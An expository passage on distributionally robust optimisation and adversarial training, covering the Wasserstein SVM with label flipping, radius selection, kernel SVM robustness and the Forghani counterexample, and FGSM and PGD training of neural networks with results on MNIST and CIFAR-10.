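Training labels can be wrong too. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues let the adversary flip the label of a unit of probability at a price κ. If inputs have no limits, the learner solves

minimise over w, b and λ: λρ + (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), 1 + yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − κλ)

subject to ‖w‖∗ ≤ λ

The last entry in the maximum is the hinge loss with the opposite label, minus the penalty for flipping. It is largest for examples that the classifier gets right by a wide margin, so the adversary prefers to flip those. In the two-point example, flipping either label raises the loss from 0 to 3. If κ = 1, the adversary gains 3 per unit of cost by flipping labels and only 2 by moving inputs, so it flips the labels on a quarter of the probability mass and causes an expected loss of 0.75. Above κ = 1.5, moving inputs is better. As κ goes to infinity, the last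 entry disappears and the problem reduces to the ordinary norm-penalised SVM, so using that SVM amounts to assuming that every label is correct.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues tested the model on pairs of similar handwritten digits, with 500 training images per trial and 100 trials. With a linear classifier, κ = 0.25 gave the best test accuracy at every radius, and accuracy stayed near its peak over a wider range of ρ than with the ordinary penalised SVM. They then chose all settings by cross-validation and used kernels, which allow curved boundaries. With a polynomial kernel, allowing for label flipping raised the accuracy of telling 3 from 8 from 95.2% to 97.0%, and of telling 4 from 9 from 95.0% to 96.5%. With a Gaussian kernel, the gains were only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, less than the standard deviation across trials.

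The improvement doesn't prove that the digit labels contained errors. Letting the adversary flip labels easily penalises very wide margins, which is another form of regularisation and may help even when all the labels are correct.

### Adversarial training as a special case

The Wasserstein distance used so far limits the average movement. More generally, the Wasserstein distance of order p is the smallest possible value of

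(expected value of distanceᵖ)^{1/p}

As p grows, long moves count for more, and at p = ∞ only the longest move counts. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes this as the difference between an average budget and a limit on the largest displacement.

Letting the adversary choose any distribution in the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε is equivalent to letting it move each example by up to ε. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* proves this. No probability may move further than ε, so the loss at each destination is at most the worst loss within ε of the original example, and the expected loss is at most the average of those worst losses. The adversary reaches this average by moving every example to its worst point, and the resulting distribution is still in the ball. The proof doesn't use linearity or convexity, so it also covers neural networks with a continuous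 loss. Standard adversarial training is therefore distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) with an ∞-Wasserstein ball.

If no move is longer than ε, the average move isn't either. The ∞-Wasserstein ball therefore lies inside every ball of finite order with the same radius, and *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) concludes that the adversary who perturbs the distribution is the more powerful one. The difference can be large even for two points:

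| Adversary, for points 1 and −1 with w = 2 | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|
| moves each example by up to 0.25 | 0 |
| moves whole examples by 0.5 in total | 0 |
| moves probability at a cost of 0.25, within [−1, 1] | 0.375 |
| moves probability at a cost of 0.25, anywhere | 0.5 |
| as above, and may also flip labels at κ = 1 | 0.75 |

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, worked out the orders in between for regression with a squared loss. For p between 2 and ∞, the adversary effectively gives each example its own budget tᵢ, subject to

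(average of tᵢᵖ)^{1/p} ≤ ρ

At p = ∞, the adversary can move every example by up to ρ, which is ordinary adversarial training. At p = 2, the worst loss is the square of the sum of the root-mean-square error and ρ times the dual norm of the coefficients. If changes to the inputs are limited in the ℓ∞ norm, minimising this loss gives the square-root Lasso, an established variant of the Lasso.

When p < 2, the worst-case expected squared loss is infinite. For example, with p = 1, moving a share γ of the probability a distance ρ/γ has a transport cost of ρ but adds roughly γ(ρ/γ)² = ρ²/γ to the expected loss, which grows without limit as γ approaches zero. The worst case is therefore finite only if the loss grows no faster than the transport cost.

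### Choosing the radius

If the ball contains the true distribution, the worst expected loss is at least the expected loss on new data, for every classifier at once. One approach is therefore to make ρ large enough for this to hold with, say, 95% probability. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues derive such a radius for distributions whose tails are light enough, using a theorem of Fournier and Guillin. For large n and d features, it shrinks in proportion to

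n^(−1/(d+1))

Halving ρ takes about 2,000 times as many examples with ten features, and more than 10²³⁶ times as many with the 784 pixels of a digit image. In general, a ball that must contain the true distribution cannot shrink at a faster rate as examples are added.

But the ball doesn't have to contain the true distribution, because the learner only needs the worst loss over the ball to exceed the true expected loss. So ρ‖w‖∗ only has to cover the difference between the average loss on the sample and its expected value. For linear classifiers, that difference shrinks roughly like n^(−1/2). Blanchet and co-workers showed that radii of this order are asymptotically optimal, even though the balls are too small to contain the true distribution reliably. At this rate, halving ρ takes only four times as many examples, whatever the number of features.

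Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove a finite-sample guarantee with the same rate up to a logarithmic factor. The guarantee requires upper and lower bounds on the weights, and they admit that the lower bound is restrictive for classification. Both formulas also contain constants that depend on the tails of the unknown distribution. In their experiments, they chose ρ by cross-validation, as one would choose the penalty of an ordinary SVM. The theory therefore gives more guidance on how fast ρ should shrink than on its value for a given dataset.

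For regression, Stefansson and colleagues show that the radius ρ can be set without knowing how noisy the data are. Their threshold for ρ is a ratio whose numerator and denominator are both proportional to the noise level, so the noise level cancels. With normally distributed noise and bounded inputs, a radius of order n^(−1/2) gives an average squared prediction error of the same order on the training inputs.

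### Solvers and newer versions

General-purpose solvers are slow on the Wasserstein SVM when the dataset is large. *Fast Epigraphical Projection-based Incremental Algorithms for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Support Vector Machine* (Li, Chen and So, 2020) presents two methods that update w and λ together, using a small part of the data at each step. One takes a gradient-like step on a small batch and then moves to the nearest point with ‖w‖∗ ≤ λ. The other takes a single example and exactly minimises its loss plus a penalty for moving away from the current w and λ. This minimisation is manageable because the loss has only three linear pieces, so the algorithm can check which are active at the solution.

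Li and colleagues guarantee that the error bound shrinks by a constant factor with each pass through the data if the dual norm is ℓ1 or ℓ∞ and the SVM has no additional squared penalty. For the ℓ2 norm, they need an extra regularity condition to guarantee this rate. Without it, the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k after k passes. They report that their methods were orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones, and that the gap widened as the problems grew.

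*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Multiclass Support Vector Machine* (Ibrahim, Rozas and Gebraeel, 2024) extends the model to more than two classes. Each class has its own weight vector, and the loss compares the score of the true class with that of the highest-scoring other class. The training problem stays convex, and λ must be at least the dual norm of the difference between any two weight vectors. The usual alternative is to train a separate classifier to distinguish each class from all the others. On simulated data with unbalanced classes and fewer features than classes, the new model's best accuracy was between 2.9 and 26 points higher than that of a robust version of this alternative. The advantage disappeared when there were more features than classes.

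On four standard datasets, allowing for label errors improved the best accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points over the same model with plain regularisation. On a fifth, which recorded machine faults, plain regularisation was more accurate, at 69.4% against 67.3%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that this dataset has few wrong labels, which would make protection against them too cautious. The comparison is also limited because they tried only values of κ up to 1 for the more general model, which excluded plain regularisation, the special case κ = ∞.

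A federated version trains one classifier across several organisations without sharing their data. Ibrahim, Rozas and colleagues (2024), in *FDR-SVM*, give each organisation a Wasserstein ball around its own data and let the adversary choose one distribution from each ball. The worst-case expected loss is then a weighted average of the local worst-case losses, so each organisation can compute its own and share only model parameters or gradients.

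They tested three algorithms on seven datasets, each split among four participants. On every dataset, at least one of the three matched or beat all the earlier federated methods in F-1 score, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The lead ranged from zero on banknotes to 0.056 on data about Parkinson's disease. On simulated pump faults, a robust SVM trained centrally still scored higher, at 0.903 against 0.883, when one class made up 90% of the training data. On the balanced pump data, adding the term that guarantees convergence lowered one algorithm's score from 0.918 to 0.817.

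Two papers from late 2026 extend this idea. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* combines it with the multiclass loss and privacy protection. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* lets the adversary also change how much weight each participant gets, and needs only some of the participants in each round.

### Is it only a new name for regularisation?

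If the adversary cannot change labels and the input space is unbounded, the Wasserstein SVM has the same objective and solutions as the norm-penalised SVM. Calling the penalty coefficient a radius therefore does not make the classifier more robust. The worst case is also hard to take literally as a threat, because it moves a vanishingly small amount of probability arbitrarily far. If we choose the radius ρ by cross-validation, we set the coefficient by the usual procedure.

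The overlap extends well beyond SVMs. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, give general conditions under which a Wasserstein worst case equals a regularised loss, covering many regression, classification and risk problems. In their view, the regularised form is easier to solve, while the robust form gives the regularisation coefficient a meaning and lets the learner choose a distance suited to the data.

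The objection is right about this special case, but it doesn't apply to the versions with input limits or label flips. Those versions have different objectives and can produce different classifiers, but their measured gains are mostly small and can be negative, as on the machine-fault data.

The equivalence also fails when we count errors instead of measuring hinge loss. Pushing a misclassified example further past the boundary adds no error, so the adversary no longer benefits from moving a tiny share of the probability a long way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys a result by Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2023), who showed that the robust problem then amounts to minimising a regularised ramp loss, which levels off for badly misclassified examples. This makes it less sensitive to outliers than the hinge loss, but it isn't convex.

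The worst error rate of a trained classifier is still easy to compute. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give linear programmes for the highest and lowest error rates over the ball. In the two-point example, both inputs are 1 unit from the boundary, so an adversary with a budget of 0.25 can move a quarter of the probability onto the boundary, and the worst error rate is 25%. The SVM objective at w = 2 gives a looser bound of 50%. If the radius is large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with 95% probability, the highest and lowest error rates form a 95% confidence interval for the classifier's true error rate, which a regularisation penalty alone doesn't provide.

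All of these guarantees assume that the ball is centred on a reasonable distribution. If a poisoner has corrupted part of the training data, the ball is centred on the wrong one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) studies this problem for the same SVM.

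## Does the problem stay convex when the SVM uses a kernel?

Training a kernel SVM against changes to its inputs is still a convex problem, but the learner usually can't compute the objective exactly. Researchers either assume the adversary changes points in the kernel's feature space, where the worst change has a formula, or keep the changes in the inputs and approximate their effect.

### Kernels and feature space

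A feature map Φ turns each input x into a list of features Φ(x). A kernel SVM applies the linear classifier sign(w·Φ(x) + b) to those features. No threshold on x separates the earlier positive examples at 1 and −2 from the negative one at −1. But with Φ(x) = (x, x²), w = (1, 1) and b = −1, the score is x² + x − 1, which equals 1 at both positive examples and −1 at the negative one.

The list of features can be very long or even infinite, so the learner avoids writing it out. If the penalty grows with the length of w, the best w is a weighted sum of the vectors Φ(xᵢ), a fact called the representer theorem. The score is then

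f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

where the kernel k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′) measures how similar two inputs are. The learner only has to compute kernel values and choose the αᵢ and b. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖₂²/(2s²)), equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length scale s. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

### Convex for the learner, hard for the adversary

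For a fixed change δ, the score w·Φ(x + δ) + b is still linear in w and b, so the worst-case loss is convex in them for the same reason as with a linear SVM.

The adversary's problem is harder because the score is no longer linear in δ, so the dual norm doesn't give the worst change. If the adversary in the example can move each input by up to 0.5, its best option is to move the positive example at 1 to the left and the one at −2 to the right, which lowers both scores to −0.25. Against a linear classifier, it would move both in the same direction. With hundreds of coordinates, the score can have many peaks and troughs, so a gradient search may stop at one that isn't the worst case.

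The representer theorem also fails. The worst-case loss depends on the score throughout a ball around each example, so the best f may need kernel functions centred at points other than the training examples. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists a version of the theorem for exact robust training as an open problem. The learner's exact problem is convex in f. The paper describes adversarial training of kernel machines as non-convex, but that is true only of the adversary's search.

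### A total budget in feature space

Xu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by letting the adversary change the feature vectors directly. In feature space the classifier is linear, so their proof for linear SVMs carries over. If no classifier of this form separates the training examples, then for every w and b

max over Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(Φ(xᵢ) + δᵢ) + b)) = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·Φ(xᵢ) + b)) + c‖w‖

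Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length in feature space. The right-hand side is the objective of a kernel SVM with a norm penalty.

With a Gaussian kernel, however, some classifier separates any set of distinct training points, whatever their labels. The non-separability condition therefore never holds, and the penalised objective is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

The bound is exact at the trained SVM. At least one training example has a margin of 1 or less, because otherwise shrinking w and b slightly would lower the penalty without raising any loss. The adversary can use its whole budget on that example. But another classifier may have a smaller worst-case loss, so the SVM need not solve the min-max problem.

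### From input changes to feature changes

Real attackers change inputs, so Xu and colleagues also work out how far a change to the input can move the feature vector. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖² = k(x + δ, x + δ) + k(x, x) − 2k(x, x + δ)

For the Gaussian kernel with width s, an input change δ moves the feature vector by a squared distance of 2 − 2exp(−‖δ‖₂²/(2s²)). With s = 1, an input change of length 0.5 moves the feature vector by 0.485. A classifier that withstands every feature change of length 0.485 therefore withstands every input change of length 0.5.

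Such a link exists for any continuous kernel on a bounded region. It fails for the kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise, because any change to the input, however small, moves the feature vector by √2. Xu and colleagues use the link to extend their consistency proof to kernels. They pair training and test examples in the input space and then show that the paired examples are also close in feature space, because a finite number of small cells can't cover an infinite-dimensional space.

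An appendix contains a stronger claim, that the two kinds of robustness match exactly for kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs. According to this theorem, the highest score the adversary can reach by moving x up to a distance c equals the highest score it can reach by moving Φ(x) anywhere within the corresponding ball in feature space.

Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, disprove this with a Gaussian kernel and w = Φ(x). The score of any input x′ is then k(x, x′), which has its maximum of 1 at x. Moving the input away from x therefore can't raise the score, but moving the feature vector in the direction of w can. With s = 1 and c = 0.5, the maximum score is 1 when the input moves and 1.485 when the feature vector moves.

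The error is the assumption that the feature vectors of real inputs come arbitrarily close to every point of the feature space, when only their weighted sums do. With a Gaussian kernel, for example, every feature vector has length 1.

The counterexample refutes only the equality. The inequality still holds, so the feature-space ball still covers every allowed input change. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi note that Xu and colleagues use the false theorem nowhere else, so their results on kernel SVMs and consistency are unaffected.

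### Why feature-space budgets are cautious

Most points in the feature-space ball don't correspond to any input. With a Gaussian kernel, inputs map to a curved surface on a sphere of radius 1, while the ball extends in every direction, including off the sphere. In the counterexample, the worst input change lowers the score of a positive example at x from 1 to 0.88, while the worst feature change lowers it to 0.52.

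For larger changes, the guarantee becomes useless. Suppose b = 0. Since Φ(x) has length 1, no score can exceed ‖w‖, so an adversary who may move the feature vector by 1 can cancel any score. The ball reaches radius 1 when the input change has length 1.18s. For an image of 784 pixels and s = 2, this means changing every pixel by about 21/255 of the brightness range. Beyond this point, no classifier can pass the feature-space test on any image, however well it withstands real attacks.

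### Training against feature-space changes

The ball still leads to convenient training problems. Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, give every example its own ball of radius ε′, just large enough to cover all input changes of length ε. They minimise

½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·Φ(xᵢ) + b) + ε′‖w‖)

This kernel problem is convex and has the same form as the linear problem with a per-example budget, including the norm inside the hinge. The paper relies on the appendix theorem but needs only the inequality, which still holds. It also describes the ball as a tight cover of the real changes, which the counterexample contradicts.

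Computing all the kernel values for a large dataset is slow, so each training step uses one random example and approximates the kernel with one random cosine feature. Wu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, under assumptions about the kernel and the solution.

For regression with a squared loss, *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* derives the worst loss under a feature change of length δ:

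(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²

where ‖f‖ is the length of w in feature space. Training uses the kernel version of the reweighted ridge regression for linear models, and each regression takes on the order of n³ operations. The kernel also determines which input changes the ball covers. It contains an ℓ2 ball of inputs for the Gaussian kernel and an ℓ1 ball for a kernel that decays with the ℓ1 distance.

If the noise is Gaussian and the true function belongs to the model class, a radius proportional to 1/√n has the same kind of guarantee as in linear regression, and it can be set without knowing the noise level. In experiments, this default often did about as well as kernel ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty. The feature-space adversary is therefore a useful regulariser even where it is a poor model of an attacker.

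### Penalising the input gradient

Yadav and colleagues keep the adversary in the input space and approximate the damage instead. They use kernel logistic regression, which replaces the hinge loss with the logistic loss. For a small change δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ·∇f(x)

where the input gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate of x. If each coordinate may change by up to ε, the score can change by about ε‖∇f(x)‖₁. The loss then rises by about that amount times the slope of the logistic loss.

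Both the slope and the gradient depend on f, and their product need not be convex. But the slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than 1. Replacing it with 1 gives

minimise over f: Σᵢ [log(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁] + (λ/2)‖f‖²

The gradient at a fixed point is linear in f, so its norm is convex, and so is the whole objective.

For a linear classifier, ∇f(x) is w, so the new term becomes nε‖w‖₁ and is added outside the loss. This is the ℓ1 weight decay that Goodfellow and colleagues found harsher than adversarial training.

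The approximation can also underestimate the effect of a perturbation, because it ignores the curvature of the score. For example, the score x² + x − 1 has zero gradient at x = −0.5, so a negative example there incurs no penalty, even though moving it by 0.5 in either direction raises its score by 0.25. The formula is therefore an upper bound on the linearised loss, but not always on the true worst-case loss. Curvature may well matter at the budgets in the experiments, because changing all 784 pixels by 16/255 moves an image by 1.76, close to the Gaussian kernel's length scale of 2.

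The approximate problem does have a finite solution:

f(x) = Σᵢ [αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + βᵢ·∇k(x, xᵢ)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the training input xᵢ. Each example now contributes one number αᵢ and a vector βᵢ with as many entries as the input. With 12,000 training images of 784 pixels, that makes about 9.4 million coefficients.

To train the model, Yadav and colleagues use the fact that ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ is the largest value of δᵢ·∇f(xᵢ) when every entry of δᵢ lies between −ε and ε. This turns the penalty back into an adversary, but one whose gain is linear in δᵢ. The algorithm stores a δᵢ for every example and repeats these steps:

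1. Pick a random batch of examples and compute the scores and input gradients there.
2. Adjust each αᵢ in the batch to reduce the prediction error, and each βᵢ to counter the current δᵢ.
3. Move each δᵢ along the input gradient computed in step 1, and cut off any entry that leaves the range from −ε to ε.

Convergence is guaranteed only for λ > 0. Training a two-class model took about 15 minutes, compared with 5 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression.

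With more than two classes, each βᵢ would be a matrix with one column per class. Yadav and colleagues save memory by requiring each matrix to be the product of two vectors. The set of such matrices isn't convex, so their ten-class training problem isn't convex either. Training took about 24 hours, compared with 12 minutes for adversarial training of LeNet, a small convolutional neural network.

### Kernel machines compared with neural networks

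The most striking result comes from KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes. When an attacker could change every pixel by up to 40/255, a kernel logistic regression model with a Gaussian kernel and only ordinary training kept 73.4% accuracy, while an adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0%.

But Yadav and colleagues had trained that LeNet against changes of at most 16/255, and the test allowed changes two and a half times as large. A network trained at 40/255 would make a fairer comparison. The kernel model's robustness also came with lower accuracy on unaltered images, among the lowest in the comparison. Its adversarially trained version reached 88.4%, against 95.5% for an ordinary LeNet.

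Other kernel machines did much worse at the same budget. All the models in this table had ordinary training:

| Model on KMNIST | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 40/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian kernel, logistic loss | 92.3% | 12.5% |
| Laplacian kernel, squared loss | 92.6% | 13.5% |
| Gaussian kernel SVM | 93.1% | 3.9% |
| LeNet | 95.5% | 4.1% |
| WideResNet, a larger network | 98.6% | 0.05% |

The study's main text gives 16.2% for the Gaussian SVM, but its appendix gives 3.9%. With a Gaussian kernel and a squared loss, accuracy was 12.5%, so a kernel alone doesn't produce the high figure. The loss, the length scale and the way the model was fitted could all contribute, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

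For each of 423 KMNIST test images, Yadav and colleagues also searched for the smallest change that fooled each model. For the median image, kernel logistic regression withstood nearly twice as large a change as the adversarially trained networks. This is better evidence for the kernel model because it doesn't depend on a single budget, although the networks' training budget still affects the comparison.

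These figures are upper estimates of true robust accuracy, because the attacks may miss the worst change. Yadav and colleagues checked most of their models with a second attack that estimates gradients from the loss values alone. This attack was usually weaker than the gradient-based ones, so they found no sign that misleading gradients had inflated the results. They report this check for the ordinary Gaussian logistic model on two other datasets, but not on KMNIST. They concede that attacks designed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, but think this unlikely because the kernel models' loss should be smooth.

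The adversarially trained kernel model, with a length scale of 2, kept 82.4% accuracy against gradient attacks of 20/255, but the feature-space bound can't establish whether it would withstand all attacks of that size. The feature-space ball for these attacks has a radius of 0.95, so the bound could certify an image only if the image's feature vector pointed almost exactly along the weight vector.

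The advantage also depends on the data. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks by up to 4 percentage points on four of five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. However, LeNet was more robust than the kernel machines to ℓ∞ attacks. On three tabular datasets of personal, banking and website data, kernel machines were more robust on two and a neural network was clearly more robust on the third.

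## How is the same objective used to train neural networks?

A kernel SVM only learns how to weight a fixed list of features, whereas a neural network also learns the features. The network passes the input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns a number z into max(0, z). The parameters θ are the weights and constants of all the layers.

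The min-max objective is the same as for the SVM, but the worst change to an example no longer has a formula, so the learner has to search for it. It can do so using backpropagation, which is already part of ordinary training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to θ, and moves θ a short way in the opposite direction. Backpropagation computes this gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network. The same two passes can also give the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss.

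### From adversarial examples to the min-max problem

Attacks on neural networks began to attract wide attention after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that changes too small to see could make accurate image classifiers fail. They searched for an image x′ close to x that the network assigns to a chosen wrong label t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the search as

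minimise over x′: c‖x − x′‖₂² + L(θ, x′, t)

with all pixel values kept in their normal range. Trying different values of c leads to the closest image that fools the network. Szegedy and colleagues also kept a pool of such images and mixed them into the training data of a digit classifier, which reached a test error below 1.2%. But each search takes many gradient computations, which made the method too slow for regular use in training.

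Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single gradient step, FGSM, and minimised the average of the ordinary loss and the loss on the altered example. They recomputed the alterations throughout training to target the current network. With ε = 0.25, the error of a digit classifier on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same size instead, the error was still 86.2%, because random changes mostly cancel out. They described adversarial training as minimising "the worst case error when the data is perturbed by an adversary", but derived a worst-case loss only for logistic regression.

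Huang, Xu and colleagues published the general formula for networks in November 2015, in *Learning with Adversary*. The formula gives each example its own perturbation budget, measured in any norm, and training minimises the sum of the worst-case losses. A later version, *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015), acknowledges that Goodfellow and colleagues had already discussed this kind of formulation, mainly as a form of regularisation.

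Huang and colleagues approximated the worst change with one gradient step. They tested a network with two hidden layers on digits, using an ℓ2 attack of size 1.5. Accuracy under attack was 9.1% with ordinary training, 71.3% with Goodfellow and colleagues' method, and 86.0% with the new method. The new method's lead over Goodfellow's is probably due in part to the choice of norm, since it also trained the network on ℓ2 changes. Against an attack that moves every pixel by the same amount, the two methods were only 1.2 points apart.

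Mądry and colleagues credit a version of the same problem to a second paper from the same month, by Uri Shaham, Yutaro Yamada and Sahand Negahban. It appears to be the first to present neural network training as robust optimisation, though Huang and colleagues had written down the formula days earlier without using that name. Shaham and colleagues placed an uncertainty set around each example, cited Xu and colleagues' work on SVMs, and derived FGSM training as the special case where the set is an ℓ∞ ball.

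The formula therefore predates the 2017 work of Mądry and colleagues, who added a stronger attack, evidence about how well that attack solves the inner problem, and tests against many other attacks. They point out that testing only against FGSM can mislead. For example, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy on digits at ε = 0.7, but an adversary who may change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

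### One gradient step

FGSM follows from treating the loss as linear in the input. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, computed at x. For a small change δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

Only the term g·δ depends on the adversary, so the problem is the same as for a linear classifier, with g in place of −yw. The largest value of g·δ is ε‖g‖∗, and for the ℓ∞ ball the adversary reaches it with

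δ = ε sign(g)

FGSM is therefore the exact solution of the inner maximisation once the loss is linear. Other norms give one-step attacks in the same way.

For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, the direction of the gradient doesn't depend on x, so a single FGSM step is exact. With the hinge loss, the gradient is zero when the margin is above 1, so FGSM leaves such an example unchanged even if a change of size ε could push the margin below 1. Following the gradient of the score instead of the loss avoids this.

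In a neural network, the gradient of the loss changes with the input. A direction that raises the loss at x may lower it further along, so one long step can overshoot the point where the loss is highest.

### Several steps: training with PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Strictly speaking the attack is an ascent, since it raises the loss, but the usual name comes from treating it as descent on the negative loss. Against an ℓ∞ adversary, training proceeds as follows:

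1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. For each example, draw a random starting change δ by picking every entry uniformly between −ε and ε.
3. With θ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ.
4. Add α to every entry of δ whose gradient is positive and subtract α where it is negative.
5. Project the result back into the uncertainty set by cutting off any entry of δ outside the range from −ε to ε. For images, also keep the pixel values within their normal range.
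6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the attack has taken k steps.
7. Replace each example x in the batch with x + δ, keeping its label.
8. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the altered batch with respect to θ, and update θ.
9. Return to step 1 with a new batch.

Steps 2 to 6 approximate the inner maximisation, and step 8 is one step of the outer minimisation. Step 8 treats δ as a constant, although δ depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack solves the inner maximisation exactly. A typical network meets these conditions only approximately.

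Each attack step needs one gradient pass (a forward and a backward run through the network), and so does the weight update. PGD training with k steps therefore takes k + 1 passes per batch, compared with one for ordinary training. For example, 50,000 images in batches of 128 make 391 batches. Going through the data 100 times takes 39,100 gradient passes in ordinary training and 430,100 with a ten-step attack.

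The signs in step 4 suit an ℓ∞ budget. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes the general rule as steepest ascent followed by projection. The attack picks the move v of norm at most α that maximises g·v, so each step is a small FGSM-like attack in the chosen norm. Plain gradient steps make slow progress because the gradient near a training example is often tiny, and fixing the step length avoids this.

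A network can also be trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks at once. At each iteration, the training attack tries one step in each of the three norms, projects each result onto the matching ball, and continues from the result with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way classified 47.0% of images correctly under all three kinds of attack, while simpler ways of combining separate PGD attacks reached at most 40.6%.

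### A network with two ReLU units

A small network shows why several short steps can succeed where one long step fails. Take one input x and the score

s(x) = max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x) − 0.1 = |x − 0.5| − 0.1

The network predicts the positive class when the score is positive. Suppose a positive example lies at x = 0 and the adversary may move it by up to 1. The score at x = 0 is 0.4, so the prediction is correct. The network misclassifies only the inputs between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6.

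At x = 0, the score falls as x rises, so every gradient attack increases x. To keep the arithmetic simple, we start PGD at the example itself instead of a random point.

| Attack | Inputs visited | Score at those inputs |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step of 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| PGD, steps of 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.15, −0.1 |
| PGD, steps of 0.35 | 0.35, 0.7, 0.35, 0.7, … | 0.05, 0.1, 0.05, 0.1, … |

FGSM steps over the dip in the score and lands at 1, where the network's confidence is unchanged. With steps of 0.25, PGD reaches 0.5, the worst point in the allowed range. It stays there because both ReLUs are at their kink, where standard software sets the slope to zero.

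Training now uses the input 0.5 in place of 0 and keeps the positive label. Both ReLUs output zero there, so the update changes only the constant −0.1. With the logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.5, the constant rises to about 0.16. The network then classifies every input from −1 to 1 as positive, as it should for this example. Other examples in the batch would normally affect the constant too.

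The last row of the table shows that PGD can also fail. With steps of 0.35, it jumps back and forth across the dip without entering the misclassified range. Random starts help, because about three in five starting points between −1 and 1 lead the same attack through that range. Repeating the attack a few times from random starts would probably expose the error.

### How well does PGD solve the inner problem?

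A network for images has thousands of inputs and many more than two ReLUs, so its loss could have many local maxima of very different heights. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, on networks trained normally and adversarially. For a given image and network, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers.

The attacks ended about as far from one another as random points in the box. On the straight line between two of these end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The inner problem therefore seems to have many separate maxima that are almost equally bad for the network. If so, finding any one of them is nearly as useful as finding the worst.

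Mądry and colleagues conjecture from this that PGD is close to the best possible "first-order adversary", an attacker who uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If no such attacker can find much higher losses than PGD does, a network that withstands PGD also withstands every other first-order attack. They compare the idea to cryptography, which protects messages only against opponents with limited computing time.

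Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture doesn't exclude rare maxima with much higher losses, and 100,000 random starts are weaker evidence against such maxima than they may seem. PGD reaches a given maximum only from certain starting points. In an image of 784 pixels, a block that covers 98% of each pixel's allowed range makes up only about one ten-millionth of the box's volume. If the starting points that lead to such a maximum filled only that block, 100,000 random starts would almost certainly miss it.

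### Results on digits and photographs

Mądry and colleagues then trained networks against PGD on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. For MNIST, each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the training attack took 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, the limit was 8/255 and the attack took seven steps of 2/255. The table gives the networks' accuracy on test images.

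| Attack on the trained network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD computed on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, the MNIST network had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM, so adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack with very little loss on clean images. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

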